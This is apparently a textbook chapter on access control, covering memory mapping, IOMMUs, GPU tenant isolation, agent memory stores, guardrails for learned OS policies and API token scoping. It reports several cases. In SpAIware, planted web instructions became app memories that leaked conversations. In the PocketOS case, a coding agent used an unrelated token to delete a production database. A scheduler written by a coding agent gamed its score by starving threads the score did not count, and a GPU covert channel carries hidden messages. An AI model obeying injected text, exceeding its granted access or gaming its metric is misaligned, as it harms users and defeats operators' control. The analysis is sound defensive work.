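The job cannot get a writable shared mapping of the test data, because Omar has only read permission on the file and the job can therefore open it only for reading. According to the Linux man page *mmap(2)*, the kernel refuses such a mapping unless the process has opened the file for both reading and writing. *Secure Memory Management on Modern Hardware* (Achermann, Hossle and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a chain of checks in which file permissions ultimately determine the bits in the page table. The kernel and the MMU together act as the reference monitor. The kernel checks the mapping request, and the MMU checks every later access.

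A process can close the file and keep using the mapping. Similarly, if Dana removes Omar's read permission, a job that has already mapped the file can keep reading it. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of reliance on a remembered permission check.

Read-only access also doesn't guarantee that the data will stay the same. Suppose Dana's agent puts a list of files in shared memory for the removal program, which checks the list and then reads it again as it moves each file. Between the two readings, the agent could replace the name of a test file with that of a results file. Linux man-pages' *memfd_create(2)* describes two ways to prevent this race. The removal program can copy the list into its own memory before checking it, or the agent can seal the shared memory against writing and the removal program can confirm the seal. The agent must give up its own writable mapping before applying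 the full write seal, so it can't change the list afterwards.

Page tables set rights for whole pages, and all the code in a process has the same rights. Capability addressing is more precise because it replaces ordinary pointers, which are just numbers, with capabilities that grant access to particular stretches of memory. A program could give a library access to 100 bytes without exposing the rest of the page. CHERI adds such capabilities to existing processor designs, and Arm's experimental Morello processor uses it. An earlier capability system, IBM's System/38, had pointers whose rights nobody could withdraw. IBM later dropped those pointers because the inability to withdraw rights had become a security liability.

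### The IOMMU

The processor's MMU does not check direct memory access (DMA) by disk controllers, network cards and graphics processors. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) between the devices and memory checks these accesses against permissions in its own tables, which it also uses to translate device addresses.

The DMA controller described earlier wrote 4,096 bytes to memory, starting at address 0x00123400. An example in the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* gives a device read and write access to 1 MB, starting at device address 0. The device may therefore use addresses 0x00000 to 0xFFFFF. Suppose the IOMMU maps these addresses, in order, to physical addresses 0x00100000 to 0x001FFFFF.

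To repeat the earlier transfer, the processor now gives the controller device address 0x23400. The last byte is at

0x23400 + 0x1000 − 1 = 0x243FF

This is inside the permitted range. The IOMMU translates the addresses, and the data arrive at 0x00123400 to 0x001243FF as before.

Suppose a faulty driver gives the controller the physical address, 0x123400, as if it were a device address. That address is above 0xFFFFF, so the table has no entry for it. The IOMMU blocks the transfer, and no memory changes.

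A transfer can also fail partway through. If it starts at 0xFF800, its last byte would be at 0x1007FF, so the first 2,048 bytes are inside the range and the other 2,048 are outside. Because the IOMMU checks page by page, the device may already have written the first half when the IOMMU blocks the second, and software should not trust the buffer's contents.

The page size also limits how narrowly a driver can restrict a device's memory access. The successful transfer crosses a page boundary, so even a mapping made just for that transfer would cover two pages, or 8,192 bytes. A carefully written driver keeps unrelated data out of both pages.

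Achermann and colleagues separate the right to use memory from the rights needed to set up that use. Suppose a program owns a buffer and wants a network card to write data to it. The program's "grant" right lets it offer the buffer, and the IOMMU driver's "map" right lets the driver change the card's table. Adding the buffer to the table requires both rights, so the program can't direct the card to someone else's memory and the driver can't expose the buffer on its own.

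Real systems have fallen short of this. Achermann and colleagues list published vulnerabilities in which an IOMMU allowed access to too large a range, and others in which a device could write to the IOMMU's own control registers and so alter the mechanism meant to restrict it. They propose a monitor that covers every translation unit in the machine, and they measured no loss of performance.

Some devices also store address translations (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026, *PAGE404*). The device requests a physical address from the IOMMU once, then uses it directly for later transfers. This saves time, but the system must then trust the device to use only the addresses it received.

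### Device files and virtual machines

On Linux, programs reach many devices through special files such as `/dev/null`, so the usual file owners, groups and modes apply. A device control group further restricts a set of processes, such as those in a container. *Device Whitelist Controller*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, defines a rule by the device's type, two identifying numbers, and the permitted operations. For example, `c 1:3 mr` lets the group read `/dev/null` and create a device file for it. A child group can never have more access than its parent. If an administrator removes a device from the parent, the child loses it too, but a device added to the parent does not automatically become available to the child.

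In the newer version of control groups, an eBPF program decides whether a process may access a device. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_DEVICE* gives an example that allows two devices, `/dev/zero` and `/dev/urandom`, and refuses all others. Such a program receives the type of access and the device's type and numbers, but not the data the process wants to send. It could therefore let an agent write to a motor controller, but it couldn't set a maximum speed.

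An administrator can also give a virtual machine a whole device, usually for speed. The administrator detaches the device from the host's driver and attaches it to VFIO, a Linux framework that lets the virtual machine control it directly. The host no longer handles each command, but the IOMMU still limits which memory the device can reach.

The hardware cannot always isolate a single device. Two devices behind an older type of bridge may look the same to the IOMMU, and two functions on one card may exchange data without going through it. Linux therefore puts such devices in one IOMMU group, which can have only one owner. In the kernel documentation's example, an administrator who wants to hand over one device must also detach its neighbour behind the same bridge from the host's driver. VFIO can run without an IOMMU, but the setting that enables this has "unsafe" in its name because a device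 could then write anywhere in memory.

### Sharing a graphics processor

Graphics processors (GPUs) run most large AI models and are expensive, so cloud companies often divide one among several customers, called tenants. With time-slicing, tenants take turns using the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets their programs run at the same time, while its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits the hardware into partitions.

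NVIDIA states that each Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partition has its own path through the memory system, including cache and memory controllers, so that a tenant who overloads one partition doesn't slow down the others. *Flex-MIG* (2025) says an A100 GPU can have at most seven partitions. This matches the chip's layout, since an A100 has seven processing clusters and *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) says a partition needs at least one cluster. *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*, part of Kubernetes SIGs' container-management documentation, notes that time-slicing has no comparable hardware isolation.

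| Method | How tenants use the GPU | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | In turns | Processing units, cache and memory |
| MPS | At the same time | Cache and memory |
| MIG | At the same time, in separate partitions | On the GH200, the counters and driver described below |

Nazaraliyev and colleagues found a gap in MIG on the GH200, an NVIDIA product that combines a processor and a GPU. The GPU can read directly from the processor's memory, but more slowly than from its own, so hardware counters record how often it reads each region. After 256 accesses, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the page to GPU memory.

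The researchers tested whether partitions share these counters. A program in one partition read a page 254 times, then paused while a program in another partition read many other pages. The first program then read its page two more times. When the second program had read more than about 360 to 380 pages, the first program's page usually stayed where it was, because the hardware had reassigned that page's counter. This happened whether MIG was on or off.

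Two cooperating programs can use this to communicate. The sender either displaces the receiver's counter or leaves it alone, and the receiver learns which by checking whether its page moves. A refined version carried about 8,500 bits per second between partitions with a 1.5% error rate. Sending a 100-character password at that speed would take about a tenth of a second, plus some time to correct errors. The bounds on authority that Miller calculated leave out covert channels like this one. This method requires only a shared chip, not a shared package service like the one the agents in the OpenAI incident needed to communicate.

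A tenant can also spy on another without its cooperation. All the partitions use one driver, so activity in one can delay the movement of memory pages in another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured these delays to identify, with roughly 90% accuracy, which language model another tenant was running. They also estimated the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the model's input, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

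NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the connection between the processor and the GPU. The coarseness does limit spying somewhat, since the attack reveals what kind of work another tenant is doing but does not read its memory. It matters less for deliberate communication, which needs only a coarse signal. Keeping untrusted tenants from sharing NVLink does not address the attack, which relies on shared counters and a shared driver. Operators who need stronger separation can give each tenant a separate machine, which costs more.

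Software that serves language models often stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text twice. If tenants share the cache, one may be able to guess the start of another's prompt and confirm the guess from a faster response. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that attackers can use shared caches to reconstruct private prompts. Hardware that encrypts memory gives tenants more protection, but it takes time and makes it harder to share memory pages efficiently.

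### A robot's commands and movements

A right over a physical device may determine very little about what happens in the world. For example, in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, programs exchange messages through named channels called topics. Optional security features let an administrator specify which topics each program may publish to or read.

Suppose an agent may publish speed commands for a small wheeled robot. If the robot is moving at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes at rate a, its stopping distance is

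d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², the robot stops in 0.7 metres. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, it needs 1.2 metres. If a person is standing 1 metre ahead when the robot starts to react, the robot stops in time on the dry floor but hits the person on the wet one. The agent sends the same message on the same topic in both cases, so an access rule for topics would allow both.

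A program between the agent and the motors could enforce a speed limit. To stop within 1 metre on the wet floor, the robot would have to stay below about 0.9 metres per second. But limiting the speed in each command does not limit the total distance, since a robot moving at that speed travels 54 metres in a minute. Withdrawing the agent's right to send commands may not stop the robot immediately either, because some controllers keep following the last command.

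The controller therefore needs rules that depend on the robot's state, such as one that stops it when a sensor detects something too close or when commands stop arriving. Like the removal program on Dana's machine, the controller can be short enough for people to check. Its safety also depends on the sensors, brakes and floor, which nobody can verify by reading the code.

### Memories that agents keep

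Many agents store text about a user or a task for use in later sessions. These memories are a resource, like files. The rights to read, write and delete them should be separate, because an agent that needs to read a user's preferences may not need to change them.

Permission to write to an agent's memory can become a way to control the agent, because the agent may treat what it reads there as instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that language models process instructions and data as a single stream and have no equivalent of the execute bit, which lets a page table mark a page as data that the processor must not execute. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, similarly argue that text sent between agents can reprogram the receiver in a way that bytes exchanged between processes cannot.

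The SpAIware attack exploited Memories, a feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS that stored information about the user for later conversations. An attacker put instructions in a website or document. When the app processed this material, it saved the instructions as a memory. From then on, it sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

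The website had no permission to write to the user's memories, but the app wrote to them on the website's behalf, which made the app a confused deputy. Because the memory remained after the conversation ended, one visit to a malicious page could expose everything the user discussed later.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies several failures in this case. The app let third-party content into storage it treated as a trusted record of the user's wishes, it could contact any server at any time, and it let private text reach an untrusted server. Blocking unknown image addresses would have stopped this particular leak, but the false memory would have remained and could have influenced the app in other ways. A rule against saving anything from outside would have stopped the attack at the start, but it would also block reasonable requests, such as remembering a recipe from a website.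 A less restrictive design could mark such text as outside material and keep it separate from the user's instructions.

### Access control on shared memories

These rights are more complicated when agents share memory. Omar's agent might record that a test file is in use until Friday. Dana's agent should be able to read this note before deleting anything, but not change it. Omar's agent should not be able to see Dana's private preferences, which are stored in the same system.

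Early designs often made no such distinctions. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists the lack of permission-aware access control among the problems of sharing everything. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes newer systems that control access to individual fields or decide what each agent sees based on its role.

In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) propose a simple rule that lets an agent see a memory only if the agent wrote it or it is marked "shared". A memory with a missing or malformed label is treated as private. A central layer, which they call the agent-system kernel, applies the rule and inserts relevant memories into an agent's prompt, so individual agents do not do their own filtering.

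In 450 trials with all memories set to private, no agent saw another's memory. By the rule of three, this shows only that the exposure rate is below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. The access rule is better evidence, because anyone can check that no agent will see another's private memory if the software follows the rule. With access restricted, two of the three models personalised their answers about as well as when they received all the information, or slightly better, and all three responded faster because their prompts were shorter.

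The guarantee depends on knowing which user a request concerns. Lum and Zhang found that memories from different users became mixed when they used the agent's identifier instead of the user's. The rule also covers only who can see a memory, not whether its content is true or safe. A compromised agent could write a false memory and mark it as shared, and the kernel might then insert it into another agent's prompt.

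Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them help develop. It lets a customer limit a memory to one agent, a group of agents called a fleet, or the whole organisation. An agent can find memories by searching or fetch one by its identifier.

In a test, an agent whose credential should not have let it read other fleets' memories could still fetch one by its identifier. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code for this route checked only that the agent and the memory belonged to the same customer, which was a failure of complete mediation. The operator fixed the flaw the next day. In a repeat test, the service refused all 36 unauthorized attempts and still allowed 36 requests from agents with the necessary rights.

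In 72 of 164 searches that should not have found a particular memory, the service returned it anyway. These searches used a key with rights over the whole organisation, so they did not exceed the credential's limits, but they show that an operator could not rely on the search filter to keep fleets apart.

MemClaw also records who wrote each memory and which earlier memory it came from. Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains of four memories and could trace every chain back to its start and identify the correct writers. Such a record would help an operator find everything that came from a bad entry. In a case like SpAIware, the recorded writer would be the user's own assistant, so the record would help less unless it also included the website that supplied the text.

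An agent with write access to shared memory may be able to override other agents' entries. When MemClaw accepted two contradictory facts, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases tested. This is useful when a fact has changed, but it could also let Dana's agent replace the note from Omar's agent, which it has no permission to edit, by writing that the test file was no longer in use. A system needs a separate rule about whose entries each agent may supersede.

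*AIM* (2026) has a language model label each memory as private or shared, which saves users the work. The retrieval system enforces these labels, so other users cannot retrieve a memory marked private, but they can retrieve a private fact that the model mislabeled as shared.

Deletion is difficult too, because an agent may have repeated a fact in a summary or in another memory. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether agents that serve several people can be useful, respect access limits and forget on request. After deleting a fact, the agent must not recover it, confirm it or reconstruct it from other information. Across 91 long scenarios with 2,218 checks, the systems tested had trouble doing all of this at once.

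## Limits on learned policies inside the operating system

Page tables determine which memory a program may use, but they don't determine whether the page it needs is in fast memory or whether the program gets any processor time. Learned policies can decide both.

### What learned policies decide

A learned scheduler chooses which ready task runs next and for how long. A learned memory manager chooses which pages stay in fast memory and which move to slower storage. A learned storage predictor estimates whether a disk will answer a request quickly, so the system can send requests that would be slow to another copy of the data. A learned congestion controller sets how much data a network connection may have in transit.

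*LDOS*, an overview on the site of the operating-systems research group SIGOPS, argues for learned policies on the grounds that hand-written rules adapt poorly to new programs and hardware. The overview comes from the Learning Directed Operating System project, run by researchers at four American universities. Linux still relies on a scheduling algorithm first proposed in 1995, and its rules can leave processor cores idle while tasks wait to run.

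Access rights barely restrict a learned scheduler, because it must be able to pick any ready task. Suppose a processor chooses every 5 milliseconds between a command from Dana's agent and Omar's job. Choosing the agent's command is permitted each time. After 20 such choices in a row, Omar's job has waited 100 milliseconds, and after 12,000 it has waited a minute. An access rule tests one choice at a time, but the condition that would protect Omar covers the whole sequence:

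w_i(t) ≤ 100 ms, for every ready task i at every time t

Here w_i(t) is how long task i has been ready without running. A memory manager that keeps moving Omar's data to slow storage does not take away any of his permissions.

*Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference scheduling choices can make. It used sched_ext, a Linux feature that lets an administrator replace the scheduler with an eBPF program. One workload combined busy batch threads with threads that compute briefly and then sleep, and another ran batch threads alongside a PostgreSQL database.

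| Scheduler | Batch throughput, first workload (thousands per second) | Delay that 99% of database requests stayed within, second workload |
|---|---|---|
| Linux default | 7.6 | 17.9 ms |
| Long turns of 20 ms | 14.3 | 4,437 ms |
| Priority for tasks that have just woken | 4.5 | 4.3 ms |

Long turns nearly doubled batch throughput, but in the second workload they made the slowest 1% of database requests take more than four seconds. The kernel permits every decision that led to both results.

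Automated search can find such trade-offs without anyone intending them. In one experiment, researchers had a coding agent write a scheduler and scored each attempt by its average improvement over the Linux default. On the first workload, the best version raised batch throughput by nearly stopping threads that compute briefly, whose work the score did not count. This scheduler was ordinary code, but training a model on the same score would reward the same behaviour.

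### Triggers, rules and actions

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose guardrails for these cases. A guardrail checks a property while a learned policy runs and takes an action if the property fails. It has three parts:

- The trigger sets when to check, either at fixed intervals (`TIMER`) or whenever the kernel calls a particular function (`FUNCTION`).
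- The rule is the condition that should hold.
- The action is what the system does if the rule fails.

A compiler would turn each guardrail into a monitor inside the kernel, as an eBPF program or a kernel module. The monitors share a small store of values, which kernel code updates with `SAVE` and reads with `LOAD`. Without this store, a guardrail on average page-fault delay would have to intercept every part of the kernel that can cause a page fault. Compiling efficient monitors automatically remains an open problem.

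The framework covers six kinds of property. The first two rows below concern the model's inputs and its sensitivity to them, and the last three concern performance and effects on the whole system.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of recent inputs match those seen in training |
| Robust decisions | Similar inputs produce similar outputs | A congestion controller does not overreact to measurement noise |
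| Legal outputs | Outputs stay within bounds | A memory allocator does not assign more memory than is available |
| Decision quality | Decisions perform well enough | A cache policy does better than removing items at random |
| Decision overhead | The model saves more time than it uses | The time spent on predictions is less than the time they save |
| Fairness and liveness | System-wide goals hold | Scheduling delays stay within limits |

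Only the requirement for legal outputs closely resembles an access rule, because a monitor can test it on a single decision. Testing the other requirements generally takes a history of measurements or a comparison with another policy.

A guardrail can take four actions:

- `REPORT` records the violation and the system's state for later analysis.
- `REPLACE` swaps the learned policy for a known fallback.
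- `RETRAIN` starts training on newer data, outside the running kernel.
- `DEPRIORITIZE` lowers the priority of some tasks or ends them, much as Linux kills a program when memory runs out.

Linux has included a different kind of run-time monitor since version 6.0. According to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), developers draw the permitted sequences of events as a state machine, and the kernel responds to a violation by writing a log message or halting the system. Replacing an unfair scheduler's policy is more useful than either response, because a log message leaves the scheduler running and a halt stops everyone's work.

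### A guardrail against starvation

One of the fairness properties that Saxena and colleagues suggest is that no ready task should starve for more than 100 milliseconds. In their notation, with invented names for the functions and values, the guardrail might look like this:

```
guardrail no-starvation {
  trigger: { TIMER(start_time, 1e7) },      // every 10 ms
  rule:    { LOAD(longest_wait_ms) <= 100 },
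  action:  { REPORT(write_log, system_state, waiting_task)
             REPLACE(learned_scheduler, default_scheduler) }
}
```

The scheduling code updates `longest_wait_ms`, and the monitor reads it every 10 milliseconds. If Omar's job has been waiting for 104 milliseconds, the wait violates the rule, so the monitor records the waiting task and switches to the default scheduler.

The measurement of wait times has to include tasks that are still waiting. If the kernel recorded a wait only when a task ran, it would miss tasks that never ran. A `FUNCTION` trigger attached to the learned scheduler would similarly not fire after the scheduler hung, because a hung scheduler makes no further calls.

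The timer also limits the guardrail's precision. If a task's wait passes 100 milliseconds just after a check, the monitor doesn't detect it until almost 110. To keep every wait under 100 milliseconds, a developer would have to set the limit far enough below 90 to leave time for the switch.

Linux already has a cruder version of this guardrail. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, if a ready task stalls under a scheduler loaded through sched_ext, the kernel removes that scheduler and returns all tasks to the default one. In the kernel's source code, Heo (2025) sets the maximum timeout at 30 seconds, 300 times the limit above. In an example log that Heo supplied with the code for this check, a system service went 6.478 seconds without running before the kernel intervened. Such a timeout can rescue a machine from a broken scheduler, but it is too long to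 keep an unfair one from slowing other people's work.

### The LinnOS test

Saxena and colleagues tested a guardrail on LinnOS, a learned policy that predicts whether a solid-state drive will answer a request quickly or slowly. It bases its predictions on the delays of recent requests and the number still pending. LinnOS is meant for storage clusters that keep copies of the same data on several drives, so if it predicts a slow answer, it withdraws the request and the system sends it to another drive.

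Saxena and colleagues studied false submits, in which the model predicts that the drive will respond quickly, the request goes ahead, and the drive turns out to be slow. One possible cause is a change in workload. The model learns what counts as "fast" from the delays in its training data, and the researchers note that a new workload can shift the boundary between fast and slow. Enough false submits can cancel the benefit of using the model.

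The guardrail checked the false-submit rate every second. If the rate was above 5%, the guardrail set a stored value, `ml_enabled`, to false, and the system returned to the default kernel policy. The developers only had to make LinnOS check this value before using a prediction and save its false-submit rate for the monitor to read.

During the test, the rate rose above 5% and the guardrail switched the model off. The moving average of storage delays then fell below that of LinnOS without a guardrail. Saxena and colleagues show this in a single graph and do not state the size of the improvement. The test shows that the mechanism can detect a failing model and recover, but not how much an operator would gain on other workloads.

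The 5% rule also leaves some failures undetected. If only 2% of requests are slow, a model that always predicts "fast" would have a false-submit rate of 2% and pass the check without ever redirecting a request. The rule also doesn't count the opposite mistake, withdrawing requests that the drive would have answered quickly. The guardrail has no condition for switching the model back on if the old workload returns.

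### SOL and Orca

SOL, an earlier framework for learned components on cloud servers, also checks models while they run. Developers write functions that validate the model's inputs, assess its outputs, evaluate its performance and respond to problems. Saxena and colleagues object that this creates a lot of work for developers and ties each check to one learned component. Several components together might cause a long memory delay, so Saxena and colleagues prefer to specify properties of the system separately from any one model. Their framework reduces the code developers have to write, but someone still has to choose a sensible rule and limit.

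Orca, a learned congestion controller, instead builds a limit into the policy. A conventional algorithm called Cubic makes the frequent adjustments to the congestion window, which is the amount of data in transit. At longer intervals, the learned part chooses a number a between −1 and 1 and changes the window to

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

The result is always between a quarter of Cubic's choice and four times it.

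Bounding each decision does not guarantee good results over time. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes test conditions in which Cubic proposed a window above 100 to use the available capacity, while Orca kept cutting it to less than 50. Each cut was within the permitted range, but the connection left much of the available capacity unused for a long time. In another test, errors of up to 5% in the measured delay made Orca choose a much smaller window. Orca's limit is also specific to congestion control, so it offers no general way to state a property such as freedom from starvation.

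### Restricting the choices

A system can also limit a learned policy to choices that engineers have already examined. For example, *Learning to Score* (2026), a paper on cluster schedulers, uses reinforcement learning to adjust only the weights in an existing scheduler's scoring functions. *MorphSched* (2026) describes another design, ASA, in which a learned router selects among expert schedulers.

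Restricting a model to choosing between existing policies also saves time. Saxena, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *On a Foundation Model for Operating Systems* that some operating-system decisions occur every few nanoseconds, too often for a large model to make each one. They suggest that such a model could choose a policy over longer periods instead.

Polymorph applies a similar restriction to a scheduler written by an AI agent. The agent writes the scheduler and a small tuning program once, and no language model runs afterwards. Every two seconds, the tuner reads how busy the processors are and how long tasks run each time they wake, then selects one of three settings. Across six workloads, the tuned scheduler improved on the Linux default by an average factor of 2.75, compared with 2.27 for the best fixed alternative. The tuner adapted to a change of workload within 2.5 seconds.

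The restriction reduced the improvement on familiar workloads. The unrestricted scheduler that the coding agent wrote achieved an average improvement of 3.95 times on the four workloads used to develop it, compared with 3.08 times for Polymorph. This advantage disappeared on two new workloads, where the figures were 2.16 and 2.19, although all the sched_ext schedulers performed similarly on those two.

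Restricting a tuner to a few settings does not make it safe if one of them can cause harm. One of Polymorph's three settings gives tasks long turns, which produced the four-second database delays in the earlier test. The tuner selects this setting when the processors are at least 99% busy and tasks run for an average of at least 400 microseconds per wake-up. It never measures the database's delays directly, so if an unusual mix of programs met these conditions, it could keep a harmful setting without detecting the problem.

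Another approach replaces the trained model with code that a language model writes in advance. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for rules specialised to one workload or machine, and *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) includes an execution verifier for generated schedulers. People can read the resulting code, and the kernel doesn't have to run a neural network. But code that passes the kernel's safety checks can still be unfair, like the eBPF scheduler that nearly stopped some threads.

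### Proving properties before deployment

Unlike testing, which only samples a model's behaviour, a proof can cover a whole range of inputs. C3 trains Orca's learned part to satisfy properties that a verifier can prove. One property limits how the controller responds to queueing delay, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller must not enlarge the congestion window if recent delays have all been at least 0.75, or shrink it if they have all been at most 0.25.

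The verifier computes the range of outputs that a range of inputs could produce. Suppose a simple controller changes the window by 6 − 10d, where d is the delay. For d between 0.75 and 1, the change must lie between −4 and −1.5. The window never grows, so the property holds for every delay in that range, including untested values.

If the formula were 8 − 10d, the change would lie between −2 and 0.5, and the property would fail for some delays. C3 scores such a result by the share of the output range that satisfies the property, which is 2/2.5, or 80%. This tells the training process how close the controller is to a proof. The training reward is

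(1 − λ)R + λV

where R is the usual reward for performance, V is the verifier's score, and λ sets the balance between them. The best version used λ = 0.25.

A neural network has many layers, so the verifier calculates an output range that may be wider than the real one. The verifier can therefore fail to prove a true property, but it will not certify a false one. Dividing the inputs into smaller parts makes the calculation more precise.

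Yang and colleagues divided the delay range into 50 parts during evaluation. Averaged over a test, the verifier could certify the property for 54–75% of the parts with C3 and 14–44% with the original Orca. C3 also reduced 95th-percentile queueing delay by 7–38% on links with small buffers and by 29–78% on links with large ones. Even for the certified parts, the certificates treated inputs other than delay as fixed at the values observed at that moment, so they did not cover every possible network state.

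This work later became Canopy, which LDOS's *Publications and Related Works* lists as an April 2026 conference paper. The project has since extended the approach to microservices, the small programs that together make up many online services. *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices* (Saxena, Vipat and colleagues, 2026) presents Galileo, which guides two existing learned controllers towards actions that keep services within their performance targets. Because policies that work well separately may interfere with each other, the project is also training several network policies with a shared representation of the system, and the LDOS overview reports progress on this. For run-time monitoring, the overview still refers to the 2025 guardrails paper.

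Saxena and colleagues object to relying on proofs in an operating system. Many methods need a model of the system to prove anything about a policy's effects. Shielding, for example, uses a checker to block or replace actions that could lead to a forbidden state in the model. Models of an operating system are hard to build and only approximate its real behaviour, so a monitor is still needed to check whether the proven property holds in practice.

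Even a perfectly fair scheduler can break a starvation rule that no task may wait more than 100 milliseconds. If 30 tasks share one processor and take turns of 5 milliseconds, each waits 29 × 5 = 145 milliseconds between turns. A proof that the scheduler follows the rule therefore has to assume a limit on the number of tasks or shorter turns, and it no longer applies if more tasks arrive than were assumed.

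C3 partly avoids this objection because its property concerns only the controller's own output, so the verifier doesn't need to predict how the network will respond. But a proof that the controller won't shrink the window when delays are low does not show that the connection will be fast, because speed also depends on the network and the other traffic.

### Harm that a run-time check misses

A monitor can respond only after something has gone wrong, unless its rule detects early signs of trouble. Suppose a drive handles 50,000 requests a second, and LinnOS's model wrongly predicts that 20% of them will be fast. If the monitor checks once a second, about 10,000 requests could be slow before LinnOS switches the model off. That may be tolerable for storage, where a request finishes late, but some delays have irreversible effects.

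The LDOS overview describes a robot running an ordinary operating system. Its navigation program worked when run by itself, but missed deadlines and failed catastrophically when an object-detection program ran alongside it. The `REPLACE` action is therefore limited too, because the default policy may also be unsafe for the task.

The rule may also measure the wrong thing. In the Polymorph test, database processes waited behind batch threads that each ran for 20 milliseconds, and the database gradually fell behind. Requests could have taken more than four seconds even if no single wait exceeded 100 milliseconds, so the starvation guardrail could have missed the problem. A rule about request delays would be more likely to detect it, but the kernel often has no information about when an application's request begins and ends.

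Even when operators measure the right thing, it is hard to choose a limit. An overloaded machine may exceed a strict limit, as in the example with 30 tasks, and changing the scheduler won't create more processor time. Saxena and colleagues suggest that operators start with relaxed limits and tighten them automatically as they learn how the system behaves. This reduces false alarms but lets more harm through at first.

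Guardrails can also interfere with each other. One might replace a scheduler because tasks wait too long, and another might restore it because throughput has fallen. The system could then switch back and forth without satisfying either guardrail.

### Users who share a learned policy

A learned policy that adapts to all users' activity can carry effects from one user to another, even if neither can open the other's files. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examined this risk in schedulers, memory prefetchers and several kinds of database component. It concluded that a user of a shared learned scheduler could submit work that distorts the scheduler's training, or infer something about other users' work from timing. The paper demonstrated attacks on three database components, which are outside the operating system but adapt to shared activity in a similar way.

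One attack targeted ALEX, a learned index that helps a database find records. ALEX is fast on typical data but has poor worst-case limits on memory use. An attacker with permission only to add records could choose keys that made the index repeatedly double part of its structure. ALEX crashed within 14 seconds on a computer with 16 GB of memory and after 12 to 15 minutes on one with 512 GB. Ordinary additions used little more than 10 GB. Every addition in the attack was permitted, as are the scheduling choices that starve a task.

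A monitor could look for users whose insertions consume too much memory, but an attacker could stay just below its threshold, mix the harmful insertions with ordinary ones, or use several accounts. A hard limit on worst-case memory use would be a better defence against this attack. Attackers could also target the guardrail actions. Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious process might trigger `RETRAIN` repeatedly, so the system has to protect that action from abuse.

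Worst-case performance guarantees do not prevent leaks. Schuster and colleagues tested PGM, a learned index with strong guarantees of this kind, on two sets of keys with different distributions. An attacker who could look up only their own keys saw average lookup times of 330 or 276 nanoseconds, depending on the distribution of everyone else's keys. With a conventional index, both averages were about 185 nanoseconds. These figures come from the clearest comparison, a test that rebuilt the index between lookups to reduce the effects of processor caches.

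They also attacked BAO, which learns from past queries how to run new ones faster. By timing a query, an attacker could sometimes tell whether someone had run it recently. For 47% of the 167 queries tested, one observable choice by BAO indicated with more than 90% precision that the query was absent from the latest training data. For 25%, such a choice indicated that it was present, also with more than 90% precision. These signals appeared in only a minority of the relevant trials, so the attack would often be inconclusive. It also required detailed knowledge of the database.

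Ordinary caches leak information in similar ways because they also adapt to what programs have done. Learning extends the problem to more parts of a system. Making every response take the same time would hide the differences, but would remove the speed advantage that justified the learned policy. Training methods that limit how much one person's data can affect a model may reduce leaks, though Schuster and colleagues found no work on learned systems that had measured the drawbacks. An operator could instead train a separate policy for each user, but each policy would have less data to learn from.

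## Credentials, passing rights on, and taking them back

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The database ran on servers at Railway, a hosting company. Page tables and sandboxes restrict programs on the machine where they run, but a remote service like Railway receives only a request and the credential sent with it.

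### The PocketOS deletion

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. To delete the volume, it needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends with its requests to show that it may use a service. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

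Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but it was an account token, which allowed any operation on anything in the account. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway deleted the volume of production data without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds. The volume's backups disappeared too, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy and helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

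Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable, and that the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster.

Railway's web dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API did not. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now has the same 48-hour delay. The company also delayed backup deletion and promised to make each token's reach clearer to the person who creates it.

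A token that could only add and remove domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent tried to do. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed but was hard to find. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists ordinary tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project, but none for particular operations. A token for the staging environment should have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume. But if Crane needed to manage production domains, a token for the production environment would also have covered the volume.

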